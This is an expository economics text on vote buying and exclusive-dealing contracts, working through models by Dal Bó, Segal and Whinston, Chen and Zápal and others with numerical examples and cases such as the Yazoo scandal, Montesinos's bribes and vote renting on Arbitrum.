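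In very large groups, a single vote can be unlikely to change the result even without such an order. If a voter thinks that each of 1,000 others is as likely to vote yes as no, she has about a 2.5% chance of breaking a tie. A loss of 10 then matters to her decision only as much as a certain loss of 0.25. If she expects 60% of the others to vote yes, her chance of being decisive is practically zero. Neeman's 1999 model relies on this effect of group size. According to Dal Bó, Neeman concludes that people's freedom to make such contracts should sometimes be limited.

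### Offers that everyone can see

Surplus offers lower the price only if members know about them. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of their model, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) show that when offers are secret, the buyer must again fully compensate a bare majority. A buyer who could hide its offers would be tempted to drop the surplus ones. Members foresee this and treat their own votes as decisive. With losses between 0 and 20, buying the committee of five again costs 60.

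Louis-Sidois and Musolff illustrate the benefit of openness with Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, who tampered with the jury at his trial in 1962. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible and kept making offers after one had reported an approach. Another juror was willing to sell his vote for help with a promotion. They think Hoffa wanted jurors to believe he had already bought the jury. The example fits majority voting only loosely, because a federal jury has to be unanimous to convict, so Hoffa needed only one juror to prevent a conviction.

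Flat offers also require less wealth than promises to pay for decisive votes. In the three-member example, a buyer making such promises must convince members that it could pay 2. A buyer making flat offers needs only 8/9, but has to spend all of it.

### Why political favours sell so cheaply

In the 1790s, Georgia legislators sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, far below its market value, and took bribes of about $1,000 each. All but two of the legislators involved lost their seats at the next election. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, use this affair, known as the Yazoo scandal, to argue that legislators can sell favours for less than they lose by granting them. They also cite Mario Biaggi, a New York congressman who used his influence to save a large Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy and received three Florida holidays worth $3,000.

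Their model has five legislators, each of whom loses 10 if a bad bill passes, as in the committee of five. A legislator also loses 5 by voting for a bill that fails. A lobbyist who would gain 14 from the bill cannot profitably pay three legislators 5 each, but can get their votes for almost nothing if they all expect the bill to pass. An autocrat who would lose 50 from the same bill would not sell it for less than 50. The lobbyist therefore does best by spending money to persuade legislators that the bill will pass.

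Rasmusen and Ramseyer also argue that a lobbyist who could afford to pay three legislators 5 each would be certain to win, which seems too strong. If two accept the 5 and three refuse, the bill fails, and each of those three would lose 10 by providing the deciding vote, so a guaranteed win in their example still costs 30.

The model could explain why legislatures ban bribery and pay for enforcement. If members would sell their votes for less than the harm the bills do them, they have little to lose from a ban and may gain from one. The model also implies that better-informed voters raise the price of a bribe. When voters punish legislators for their own votes instead of the whole legislature's record, the lobbyist must compensate each legislator for that punishment.

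This makes the Yazoo scandal awkward evidence. If voters removed legislators for supporting the sale, each legislator could have protected his seat by voting no, so he should have charged the buyers for losing it. The low price fits the model only if legislators expected to lose their seats however they voted. They may have misjudged how angry voters would be.

Legal risk can also keep prices low. Haggling increases the risk of discovery, which usually threatens a politician's career more than the lobbyist's, so she may prefer to accept a poor first offer. During Abscam, an FBI sting operation, a congressman said in the morning that he was not looking for money, then came back in the evening for a briefcase containing $50,000. Competition among sellers may also lower prices, especially for favours that any one of many legislators could provide. Rasmusen and Ramseyer accept that these forces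 lower prices, but argue that a legislator's own costs should still set a floor. Showing that a bribe was below that floor would require knowing what the favour cost the legislator, but their examples mostly compare the bribe with the buyer's gain.

### Prices in Peru and on Arbitrum

Peru has unusually good records of bribery because Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police under President Alberto Fujimori, demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed many of the negotiations. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid different people in the last years of Fujimori's government.

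Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. Most received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and the majority cost him less than $400,000 a month in total. By comparison, he paid the television channel with the largest audience $1.5 million a month.

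McMillan and Zoido explain much of the difference by bargaining power. More politicians were willing to sell than Montesinos needed, and with two votes to spare he did not depend on any one of them. But he had to control every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him. In negotiating a price, each channel was therefore like a committee member under a unanimity rule. The government fell soon after a small cable channel outside his control broadcast one of his tapes. The owners were also richer than the politicians, and McMillan and Zoido think Montesinos had more at stake with television because it could turn the whole public against him.

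The bribes to politicians were cheap for Montesinos but substantial. A member's official pay in 1995 was about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. McMillan and Zoido suggest that the bribes were slightly more than the politicians thought their reputations were worth, which would make them compensation for a personal loss. Montesinos recruited twelve defectors, fewer than the fourteen that Louis-Sidois and Musolff's theorem would require to secure ten votes. However, their model describes public offers for a single ballot, and he was secretly buying loyalty for a five-year term.

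Sales of voting power in DAOs, which are token-governed organisations, suggest that weak preferences are another reason for low prices. In April 2025, a buyer paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, to direct 19.3 million votes in an election at Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. The tokens carrying those votes were worth about $6.5 million. The Arbitrum Foundation (2025), in *DAO Discussion*, reported that the buyer used LobbyFi, a service that rents out voting power, to support a candidate for an oversight committee. A seat on the committee paid about 66 ETH for the year. Someone had earlier bought about 20.1 million votes on another proposal for 0.0652 ETH. In a Security Council election, a group called blockful spent 1.4 ETH on LobbyFi votes, which the forum thread *Governance Security* describes as a stress test.

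These prices are weak evidence that many holders each thought their votes would not matter. A participant in the Arbitrum discussion traced 98% of the tokens delegated to LobbyFi to a single wallet, whose owner seemed to be selling tokens every month. Someone who is selling off their tokens has little reason to care who oversees the organisation. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes LobbyFi as a way for passive holders to earn money from votes they would not otherwise use.

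Even with the bought votes, the candidate reached only the top five, and he needed the top three to win a seat. He said that he had not asked for the votes. One delegate attributed his loss to LobbyFi's openness, saying that others could see that someone had bought the votes, so they moved their own to rival candidates.

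## Exclusive contracts that customers sign against their shared interest

Customers who sign an exclusive contract take a risk that committee members do not, because the contract binds them even if the rival enters the market. Rasmusen and colleagues argued in 1991 that a seller could still get them to sign for almost nothing by exploiting their expectations about what other customers will do. In 2000, Segal and Whinston corrected parts of the argument and showed that a seller can also succeed when customers expect each other to refuse.

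The model has an incumbent seller, N customers and a rival that may enter the market. The incumbent is the buyer of agreement here, since it offers each customer a sum for promising not to buy from the rival. The customers decide simultaneously whether to sign. The rival sees how many have signed and decides whether to enter, and then the sellers set their prices. Customers who signed pay the monopoly price whether or not the rival has entered. Free customers, those who did not sign, pay the competitive price if the rival has entered and the monopoly price if it has not.

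The customers affect one another because the rival needs a certain volume of sales. In the 1991 version, a firm's average cost falls until it reaches a minimum efficient scale and is constant after that, and the market has room for at least two firms of that size. Segal and Whinston also considered a rival with lower running costs than the incumbent and a fixed cost of entry. Suppose this rival would earn 5 from each customer who hasn't signed and must spend 8 to enter. It enters only if at least two customers haven't signed. Each customer who signs therefore makes the others less likely to get the competitive price.

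If the rival needs f of the N customers to be free to buy from it, the incumbent needs m = N − f + 1 signatures to keep it out. In the 1991 article's opening example, the rival must serve 15 of 100 customers, so 86 signatures are enough. The calculation does not depend on the incumbent's market share. In a longer version of their reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen and colleagues point out that the theory does not apply to a seller with 70% of the market if a newcomer can operate efficiently with 10%.

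### Three customers

Lecture slides by the economist Allan Collard-Wexler (2016) contain an example with three customers, who buy in separate markets and do not compete with each other. The incumbent makes a monopoly profit of g = 9 on each customer who cannot buy elsewhere, and each customer loses θ = 12 by paying the monopoly price. The rival needs two customers who have not signed, so two signatures keep it out. In the slides, the incumbent approaches the customers in turn, but here it makes all its offers at once.

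| Other customers who sign | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from signing, before any payment | What signing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| 2 | −12 | −12 | 0 |

In the top row, the rival enters whether or not the customer signs, but a customer who signs cannot buy from it. In the middle row, the rival enters only if the customer does not sign.

If each customer expects the other two to sign, the bottom row applies and each will sign for nothing. The incumbent then earns 27, while the customers lose 36 between them. If each expects the others to refuse, nobody signs for less than 12. The incumbent could not profit by paying 12 for a single signature, because it would earn only 9 from that customer and the rival would enter anyway.

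Rasmusen and colleagues gave several reasons why customers might expect the incumbent to succeed. It controls the timing, so it can make sudden offers that expire before customers have talked to each other. Customers may also find it natural to stay with their existing supplier. They may even take the offer itself as a sign that the incumbent will succeed, since it gains nothing from contracts that fail to keep the rival out. This last reason is persuasive only if making the offers is costly, because an incumbent that can send out contracts for free might as well try even when success is unlikely.

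Other circumstances favour the customers. Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion unlikely if customers can communicate easily. In the longer reply they added that it matters whether the rival has already entered. If the rival has invested heavily and will not leave soon, a customer who signs gives up the lower price for as long as the rival survives, even if everyone else signs too. The incumbent then has to compensate customers for that loss, though exclusion might still be profitable.

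The 1991 article was also wrong to claim that customers would sign for nothing if the incumbent could afford to buy the signatures it needs at full price. It argued that customers would give up because they knew the incumbent could guarantee success. But an incumbent that could have paid 12 to two customers, and instead offers a penny to each of the three, has not guaranteed anything. If the customers expect each other to refuse the penny, they will refuse it. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2015) restates Segal and Whinston's corrected result, in which the incumbent's total payment can be anything from zero up to the full price of the signatures it needs. In their published response, Rasmusen and colleagues thanked Segal and Whinston for improving the analysis.

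### Paying two customers to bind three

The incumbent can be sure of keeping the rival out by offering slightly more than 12 to two of the customers and nothing to the third. Signing costs a customer at most 12 in every row of the table, so both accept, regardless of what they expect the others to do. The rival stays out, and all three customers pay the monopoly price. The incumbent earns 27, pays 24 and keeps 3. The third customer loses 12 even though it signed nothing. It is free to buy from the rival, but the rival will not enter to serve it alone.

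The Chicago School was right that the incumbent cannot afford to compensate every customer, since that would cost 36. Instead, it pays two customers 12 each to sign. It makes only 9 on each of them, so it loses 6 on the two contracts. The scheme is profitable only because the incumbent also makes 9 on the third customer, whom it does not pay.

The general condition follows in the same way. If fewer than m other customers sign, a customer can get the competitive price by refusing, so signing costs it θ. If m or more sign, the rival stays out in any case and signing costs nothing. The incumbent can therefore be certain of m signatures if it pays θ to each of m customers, and it need not pay the remaining N − m. Once the rival has stayed out, it earns g from all N customers. Guaranteed exclusion is profitable if

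Ng > mθ,

or equivalently if m/N, the share of customers it must sign, is smaller than g/θ. If it needs every customer, the condition becomes g > θ, which the inefficiency of monopoly rules out. This is the Chicago School's case again.

When demand is a straight line and unit costs are constant, a customer's loss from monopoly is one and a half times the monopolist's profit, as with the retailers who each lost $337.50 so that a producer could make $225. Guaranteed exclusion is therefore profitable only if the incumbent needs to sign fewer than two-thirds of the customers. With 100 customers, this means the rival must need at least 35 of them to break even. In the example where the incumbent needs 86 signatures, they would cost 129 times the profit per customer and bring in only 100 times that profit. The incumbent must then rely on the customers' expectations or approach them one at a time,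 which can cost it less.

The guarantee also requires discriminatory offers. If the incumbent had to offer all three customers the same terms, an offer of 12 would attract all of them and cost 36. If it offered less, they could refuse together. An incumbent that cannot discriminate can therefore profit only if customers fail to coordinate.

Discriminatory offers can work even when no customer is confused or pessimistic. The two customers who get 12 would sign even if they understood the whole scheme and were confident that the others would refuse, because the incumbent has fully compensated them. Conversation alone would not change their minds. The remaining customer has a reason to object, but the incumbent does not need that customer's signature.

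### Offers that customers cannot see

If customers see only their own offers, they have no good reason to expect the incumbent to pay two of them 12 each. Suppose customers A, B and C all expect it to pay A and B. The incumbent can secretly drop A's payment and offer C 1. C still believes that A and B are signing for 12 each, which would keep the rival out whatever C does, so C signs for 1. B signs for 12. The incumbent gets its two signatures for 13 instead of 24 and earns 14 instead of 3, so it would rather do this than pay both A and B.

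In their published paper, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016) show more generally that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium if they are public, but not if they are private and customers have passive beliefs, as C did. A customer with passive beliefs who gets an unexpected offer assumes that the incumbent has not changed its offers to other customers. In *Private contracting with externalities*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) reach the same conclusion for a wider class of deals, including labour relations, lawsuit settlements, licensing and the adoption of new technology.

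C might be more suspicious and ask what else the incumbent must be doing if it has made this offer. The scheme still fails under such beliefs, which economists call wary. If customers are supposed to reject anything below 12, C reasons that the incumbent expects C to reject an offer of 1 and is therefore paying 12 to A and B. C again concludes that the rival will stay out, and accepts.

The scheme would survive if a customer who got a surprising offer assumed that everyone had received the same one. C would then think that all three had been offered 1 and that the others would refuse, so C would refuse too. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer find such beliefs unrealistic, because C would have to think that the incumbent had either chosen its other offers badly or misjudged which offers customers will accept.

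Secrecy does not make the customers safe, however. All of them signing for nothing is still an equilibrium, whatever they would infer from a surprising offer, because the incumbent already gets its monopoly for free and has no reason to change its offers. Unanimous refusal is not stable. In the three-customer example, if all the customers were going to refuse, the incumbent could secretly offer two of them slightly more than 12 each. Both would accept regardless of their beliefs, and the incumbent would earn almost 3. So if nobody randomises, free exclusion is the only equilibrium left under passive or wary beliefs. But in laboratory experiments, Landeo and Spier found that secret offers reduced the incumbent's ability to exclude profitably.

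Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest several reasons why discriminatory contracts might appear in practice anyway. A customer may need different treatment because it is large enough to bring the rival in on its own. The incumbent may bind itself with a public announcement, or set a clear rule about who earns a payment, such as a minimum quantity. It could still make secret offers to customers who did not qualify, but would find it hard to withhold payment from those who did.

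Pivotal bribes, the promises to pay for decisive votes, do not have this problem. Dal Bó assumes in the 2004 version of his paper that each voter sees only his own offer, and notes that the results also hold if the offers are public. A voter who believes the promise is better off voting yes whatever the others do, so he does not need to guess what they have been offered. The buyer has almost nothing to gain by secretly cutting the promises, since it does not expect to pay them. A divide-and-conquer scheme, however, involves large payments, and it unravels because the incumbent wants to avoid them.

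The incumbent could similarly promise each of the three customers 12.01 for signing if at most one of the others signs, and 0.01 if both do. Each customer is then 0.01 better off signing in every row of the table, so all three sign and the incumbent pays 0.03 in total. The 1991 model excludes such conditional offers by design, so it shows how much an incumbent can achieve with much simpler contracts.

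### When customers compete with one another

The three customers buy in separate markets, as households do, but in most disputes over exclusive dealing the customers are shops or manufacturers that compete with each other. Fumagalli and Motta (2006), in *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, when Buyers Compete*, argue that exclusion fails if this competition is fierce. A retailer that hasn't signed can buy from the cheaper rival, undercut the retailers that have, and take their sales. Its orders may then be large enough for the rival to enter the market. In the three-customer example, a retailer that took all the sales of the other two would order as much as three customers, and the rival needs the orders of only two.

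This raises the price of a signature for two reasons. First, any single retailer can now bring about entry by refusing, so the incumbent needs them all, as it would under unanimity. Second, refusing becomes more attractive, because a retailer that refuses gains its competitors' business as well as a lower price. According to another version of Fumagalli and Motta's abstract, the incumbent cannot afford to compensate a retailer for giving up these gains. In a related working paper, *Buyers’ miscoordination, entry, and downstream competition*, they find that exclusion also becomes less likely as the number of customers falls, and would not occur if all customers bought through a single purchasing agency.

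Abito and Wright (2006), in *Exclusive dealing with imperfect downstream competition*, reach the opposite conclusion by slightly changing the assumptions. Their two retailers compete intensely, but shoppers do not see them as quite identical. If neither signs, both can buy at a low wholesale price, but competition forces them to pass on the saving and they earn almost nothing. If both sign, they pay a high wholesale price and again earn almost nothing. If only one signs, the other takes nearly the whole market, but only by selling at a price close to what it pays the rival supplier. Signing therefore costs a retailer almost nothing in every case, and a small payment is enough to get both to sign. The rival stays out even if entry would cost it very little.

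Fumagalli and Motta disagree with Abito and Wright about what happens to a retailer that signs an exclusive contract when its competitor does not. Fumagalli and Motta assume that the signed retailer cannot cover the small fixed cost of staying in business, so it closes and leaves its competitor with a monopoly. In Abito and Wright's model, the signed retailer stays open and keeps prices down. They argue that the incumbent would want it open for that reason and would use the contract to cover its fixed costs. This seems right if those costs are as small as Fumagalli and Motta suppose. Fumagalli and Motta also note that if the signed retailer stays open, both entry and exclusion are possible. Abito and Wright show that slight differentiation between the retailers then favours exclusion.

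Fumagalli and Motta's result also depends on how suppliers charge. Wright (2009), in a comment on *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, When Buyers Compete*, found errors in their analysis of two-part tariffs, in which a retailer pays a fixed fee as well as a price per unit. After he corrected them, the incumbent could again exclude the rival if economies of scale were large enough or the rival's cost advantage was not too big. *Exclusive Quality* (Argenton, 2010) reversed their main result by letting the rival sell a better product instead of the same product more cheaply. The incumbent's inferior product then stays on sale after the rival enters, and intense competition among retailers helps the incumbent.

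Weak competition among retailers can also work against the incumbent. Under exclusion, the incumbent and each retailer both add a margin to the price, which shrinks the profit they can share. Abito and Wright find that if suppliers charge only a price per unit, weakly competing retailers do better to refuse exclusive contracts and let the rival in. With two-part tariffs, the double margin disappears and the rival stays out however strongly the retailers compete.

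Another limit is the customer's right to break the contract. Simpson and Wickelgren (2007), in *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition*, show that exclusion fails if the customers are final consumers who can break their contracts by paying the incumbent its lost profit, known as expectation damages. In the three-customer example, a customer who has signed could pay damages of 9 and save 12 by buying from the rival. The rival will therefore enter, because it can sell to customers whether or not they have signed. A customer would then want at least 9 to sign, and the incumbent would gain nothing by paying it. If the customers are competing firms, however, Simpson and Wickelgren find that exclusive contracts can keep out an efficient rival even when customers can break them and there are no economies of scale. Gratz and Reisinger (2011), in *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive*,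 add that breakable contracts may benefit competition if the customers compete only moderately.

In Abito and Wright's model, the buyers are competing retailers, and competition leaves them so little profit that they have almost nothing to lose by signing exclusive contracts. They and the incumbent jointly gain from keeping the rival out, while shoppers, who are not party to the contracts, pay the higher price. The retailers therefore do not sign against their shared interest, unlike the buyers in the original model.

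Even a lone customer may be willing to sign if competition between the sellers would be mild. *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (2020) attributes this point to Farrell, who in 2005 questioned the usual assumption that sellers undercut each other until the price falls to cost. In his example, they choose quantities instead. Suppose that the price is 12 minus the total quantity sold and that production is free. A monopolist sells 6 units at a price of 6, earning a profit of 36 and leaving the customer a surplus of 18. Two sellers would each sell 4 units at a price of 4 and earn 16, and the customer's surplus would be 32. Signing therefore costs the customer 14 and earns the incumbent an extra 20, so the incumbent can pay the customer 14 in compensation and still gain 6. The rival loses the 16 it would have earned.

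## Approaching targets one at a time

In the three-customer example, an incumbent that makes all its offers at once must pay two customers 12 each to be certain of keeping the rival out. If it approaches the customers one after another, and each sees the earlier answers, it pays nothing. If the first customer refused, the incumbent would need both of the others, and each could insist on 12. It would pay them, because 24 is less than the 27 it would earn as a monopolist. The rival would stay out, and the first customer would lose 12 anyway. Expecting this, the first customer signs for nothing. The second does too, because the incumbent would pay the third 12 if the second refused.

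This reasoning is called backward induction. It starts with what the players would do at the last possible step, uses that to work out what they would do at the step before, and so on back to the beginning.

### The committee of five, asked in turn

*Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) analyses a game that fits the committee of five. The buyer approaches the members one at a time, each only once, and can stop at any point. A member who accepts gets her money at once and must vote yes. Everyone sees the answers. The buyer can't recover money already spent, so it carries on whenever the votes it still needs would cost less than V, the value of success.

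Every price then follows from one rule. If a member's refusal would make the buyer give up, she can insist on 10. If the buyer would still go on to win without her, she accepts a token amount, treated here as zero. The table shows how much the buyer would still have to spend from each position.

| Votes still needed | Members not yet asked | Further cost if V = 15 | Further cost if V = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
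| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 (gives up) | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 (gives up) | 30 (gives up) |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 (gives up) | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If V = 15 and the first member refuses, the buyer needs three of the remaining four. The second member could block the buyer by refusing too, so she would cost 10. The buyer would then need two of the last three. If the third member refused, the buyer would have to pay 20 for both of the last two, which is too much, so the third would also cost 10. The total of 20 exceeds 15, so the buyer would give up as soon as the first member refused. The first member can therefore insist on 10. Once she has accepted, the buyer needs only two of the remaining four. If the second member refused, the buyer could still win by paying 10 to one of the others. Her refusal would achieve nothing,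 so she signs for nothing, as does the third.

Now let V be 25. If the first member refuses, the next one can still stop the buyer by refusing too, so her vote would cost 10. Once it had that vote, the buyer would need two of the remaining three. No later refusal would stop it, because it would be willing to pay 20 for the last two votes if it had to. The buyer could therefore win for 10 in all, so it would carry on after the first refusal. Since refusing wouldn't stop the buyer, the first member signs for nothing, and so do the next two.

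A buyer who values success at less than 10 therefore fails to get the proposal passed, one between 10 and 20 pays 10, and one above 20 pays nothing. The members lose 50 between them whenever the proposal passes. The total payment falls as V rises because a buyer who values success more would persist through more refusals. The prospect of payments after a refusal persuades members not to refuse, so the buyer never has to make them. As with payments for decisive votes, the buyer gains if the members think it values success more than it does.

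The buyer also needs money in reserve. With V = 25, the first member might refuse, the second take 10, and the third refuse. The buyer would then need another 20, so to end up spending nothing, it must be able to spend 30. Chen and Zápal similarly note that when a buyer only promises to pay, the threat behind the low prices is not credible if its budget is below the combined losses of the cheapest majority.

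The saving comes from the buyer's freedom to react to each answer. Chen and Zápal find that if the buyer must make all its offers at the start, it has to compensate a bare majority in full, even though the members answer in turn. This costs 30 for the committee of five. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, where voting in turn made small committees more expensive to buy, the buyer also fixes its offers beforehand.

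### A hundred customers

Segal and Whinston worked out the general case for exclusive dealing in their 2000 comment. A customer who has signed pays the monopoly price even if the rival enters, so an incumbent that already holds S signatures gains only g(N − S) by keeping the rival out. Suppose so many customers have refused that it needs everyone who is left. Completing the set costs θ(m − S), and this is worth paying if S is at least

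(θm − gN) / (θ − g).

Call this number t₁. If the incumbent can afford exactly one more refusal, customers approached after the t₁th signature know that refusing is useless and sign for nothing. The incumbent has to pay only for the signatures up to t₁, so t₁ takes the place of m in the formula and gives a lower threshold, t₂. In general,

tₖ₊₁ = (θtₖ − gN) / (θ − g), with t₀ = m,

rounded up to a whole number each time. Once a threshold reaches zero or below, the incumbent would continue from that position even without a single signature.

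Suppose there are 100 customers, the monopoly profit on each is g = 10, each loses θ = 14, and the incumbent needs 94 signatures. Buying all 94 at full price would cost 1,316 and bring in only 1,000, so the incumbent could not profitably guarantee exclusion with simultaneous offers. With sequential offers, whether it would continue after a refusal depends on how many signatures it already has. After six refusals, the threshold is 79 signatures, because buying the other 15 would cost 210 and the incumbent would gain 10 on each of the 21 customers not yet signed. After five refusals, the threshold is 27, because getting from 27 signatures to 79 would cost 728 and the gain would be 730. After four refusals, the incumbent would continue even with no signatures, because it would have to pay only the first 27 customers, at a cost of 378. The first customer's refusal therefore would not prevent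 exclusion, and the incumbent can secure it without paying anyone.

Segal and Whinston state in a corollary that splitting the same market among enough small customers always has this effect. The reason is that the gap between each threshold and N grows, apart from rounding, by a factor of θ/(θ − g) at every step. Here the factor is 3.5, so the gap goes from 6 to 21 to about 73 and then past 100. The number of steps depends on the share of the market the incumbent must sign, not on the number of customers. With more customers, however, the incumbent can tolerate more refusals, and eventually enough to make the first signature free.

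Joining customers together has the opposite effect. If the hundred formed ten purchasing groups of ten, a single free group would be large enough to bring in the rival. To keep the rival out, the incumbent would have to pay all ten groups 140 each, but it would earn only 100 on each.

The result is less simple when customers differ in size. Chen and Zápal (2022), in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, call a customer a veto buyer if it is large enough to attract the rival by itself. Suppose that two customers have size 1 and one has size 3, and that the rival enters if the customers who remain free have a combined size above 2. For each unit of a customer's size, signing is worth 11 to the incumbent and costs the customer 12. With simultaneous offers, the incumbent pays the large customer 36, keeps the rival out and earns 55, for a net gain of 19. If it can approach customers one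 at a time, it starts with the small ones. Each knows that the incumbent would still buy the large customer if she refused, so both sign for nothing. The incumbent now has 22, and signing the large customer would add only 33 at a cost of 36, so it makes no deal with that customer and the rival enters. The two small customers still pay the monopoly price, and a court that looked only at whether the rival had entered would miss their loss.

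### Good offers first, worse offers later

The buyer in these examples could get a low price even if targets coordinated. Genicot and Ray (2006), in *Contracts and externalities*, assume that targets who get offers at the same time will refuse together whenever this leaves them better off and none would rather accept while the others refuse. A target gains more from staying free when more of the others are free too. The buyer still wins by making good offers to a first group simultaneously, then much worse offers to the rest, one at a time.

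For example, consider three villagers who trade with one another. A villager who stays free gets 10 if both of the others stay free, 6 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. An employer earns 7 from each villager it signs, before paying them.

The employer gives the first villager 10, at a loss of 3. It then approaches the second. If she refuses, the employer can sign the third for 6 and still make 1, leaving her as the only free villager, with 2. She therefore accepts 2. The third villager is now the only one free and also accepts 2. The employer has paid 14 and earned 21. The villagers had 30 between them before the employer arrived and now have 14.

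If the employer had offered the last two villagers 2 each at the same time, both would have refused and kept 6, so it has to make the bad offers separately. It also has to make the first villager a good offer, because it could not profitably go on without her. In *Principal-Agent Relationships*, an annotated list of his papers, Ray describes the result as the agents' inability to resist an invasion and keep their best payoff.

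Chen and Zápal use Genicot and Ray's names for the two phases, temptation and exploitation. In the committee of five with V = 15, the buyer tempts one member and exploits two. A committee member who has sold her vote still loses 10 if the proposal passes, whereas in Genicot and Ray's model later signatures do not affect someone who has already signed.

### Going back to those who refused

So far a refusal has been final. Segal and Whinston found that the buyer does better if it can return to targets who refused. In the committee with V = 15, suppose the buyer can make two rounds of offers. If everyone refused in the first round, the second would go as before, with 10 for one member and nothing for the two after her. Only one member can hope to collect that 10, so the others gain nothing by waiting, and the buyer can get three votes for nothing in the first round.

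If there is no last round, being able to return to the same target can hurt the buyer. The working-paper version of Genicot and Ray's article, *Contracts and externalities* (2003), finds many equilibria in this case, and in some of them the targets hold the buyer off for a time. The longest possible delay grows without limit as people become more patient, but it always ends. Even averaged over the whole period, including the delay, the targets' payoff stays clearly below what they would have had if the buyer had never come.

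Chen and Zápal attribute the difference to two opposing effects. A target who knows that the buyer may come back with a better offer has a reason to hold out. But the buyer's ability to return to others makes each target easier to replace. The first effect is stronger in Genicot and Ray's model, and the second is stronger in Segal and Whinston's.

### Members who lose different amounts

If the members' losses differ, the buyer must also decide whom to ask. Suppose V is 8 in the committee of three whose members lose 4, 6 and 30, with two votes needed. The buyer pays the first member 4. It should then approach the strongest opponent, the member who would lose 30, because she will sign for nothing. If she refuses, the buyer can still get the remaining vote for 6, which is less than 8, so refusing would not prevent her loss. If the buyer instead approached the member who would lose 6 and he refused,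 it would have to pay 30 for the last vote and would give up, so he can insist on being paid 6.

Chen and Zápal think this may explain why lobbyists spend time on their opponents. They cite Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), who found that lobbyists regularly met members of Congress from the other party, and You (2019), who found that lobbyists for free trade approached its strong opponents. The pattern fits the model, but it would also fit if lobbyists were trying to change their opponents' minds.

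The same example shows why the timing of payment matters. If the 4 is only a promise, due when the proposal passes, the buyer's remaining gain drops from 8 to 4. The buyer would then no longer pay 6 for the other vote, so the member who loses 30 can block the proposal by refusing. Paying the 4 up front makes it credible that the buyer will continue, because money already spent doesn't affect that decision. Chen and Zápal show that with such promises, the proposal passes only if V exceeds the combined losses of the cheapest majority, though it then passes for almost nothing. In the committee of five that threshold is 30, so a buyer with V = 25 fails if it can only promise payment but wins for nothing if it pays on the spot.

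How well the losses protect the committee depends on how they are spread among its members. Suppose five members lose 50 in total and the buyer pays on the spot. If each loses 10, the losses keep out only buyers with V below 10. If three lose almost 17 each and the other two almost nothing, the buyer needs V to be nearly 17, because it can get the two indifferent members' votes for almost nothing but must still be willing to pay one of the other three for their full loss.

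### What the buyer has to control

In these models, the buyer must be free to choose the order in which it approaches members, but it doesn't need to announce that order in advance. If the committee of three answered in order of seniority, and the members who lose 4 and 6 came first, the buyer would have to pay both of them. The total of 10 is more than 8, so the buyer would not start. If all members had equal losses, the order would make no difference.

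The buyer also needs members to refuse one at a time. Suppose V = 25 and two members of the committee of five could bind themselves to vote no before the buyer arrived. The buyer would then need all three remaining votes, which would cost 30, so everyone would be protected. One such member would not be enough. Nor would it be enough for members to say they intend to vote no, because a member who expects the proposal to pass has no reason to follow through.

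Members can benefit when refusals are public. A buyer with V = 15 has to pay the first member 10 because, if she refused, the later members would see it and raise their price. If refusals are hidden, the later members may keep signing for nothing, and Chen and Zápal show that in one equilibrium the buyer then gets all three votes almost free. Members only need to see who was asked and how they answered, not how much their colleagues got.

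All these prices also assume that the buyer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Iaryczower and Oliveros (2019), whose model Chen and Zápal discuss, give the targets bargaining power. Targets approached late can then demand a share of the buyer's gain, which makes the buyer less willing to pay the early ones. A personal loss from voting yes raises the price more directly, because the buyer must add it to every offer. If each member of the committee of five loses 4 by voting yes and V is 30, three votes cost 12.

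## What changes when targets can coordinate

One objection to these schemes is that real people would talk to one another. Five committee members who each stand to lose 10 could agree to vote no. Whether this stops the buyer depends on what the buyer has offered and on whether the members can hold one another to the agreement.

### Talk without commitment

Suppose the members can discuss their votes freely but cannot make binding promises. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, argue that any meaningful agreement must then be self-enforcing, meaning that the people who make it will want to keep it. Players in a Nash equilibrium might still gain by switching together. In a coalition-proof equilibrium, no group can gain from a self-enforcing agreement to deviate. Moreno and Wooders (1996) define such an agreement as self-enforcing if no smaller group within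 the deviating group could gain from a further self-enforcing deviation.

Suppose the buyer offers each member of the committee of five a flat payment of 1 for a yes vote. If all five accept, each ends up with −9. Three of them can instead agree to vote no, which defeats the proposal and leaves them with 0. If one or two of the three broke the agreement, the proposal would pass and they would get −9, so they keep it. Five yes votes are therefore not coalition-proof. The members still have to settle which three will refuse. An agreement that all five will vote no would not hold, because two could take the money without changing the result.

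The buyer could instead offer 0.01 for any yes vote and a further 10 if the vote is decisive. If all five vote yes, each ends up with −9.99, and three members would again gain by agreeing to vote no. But each of the three could then break the agreement by casting the deciding yes vote, which would bring in 10.01 and lose 10, for a gain of 0.01. The agreement would not hold, so five yes votes are coalition-proof. They would fail an older and stricter test, the strong Nash equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1959. That test rejects any outcome from which a group could gain by deviating together, even if its members would immediately abandon the deviation. Moreno and Wooders consider it too strict for this reason.

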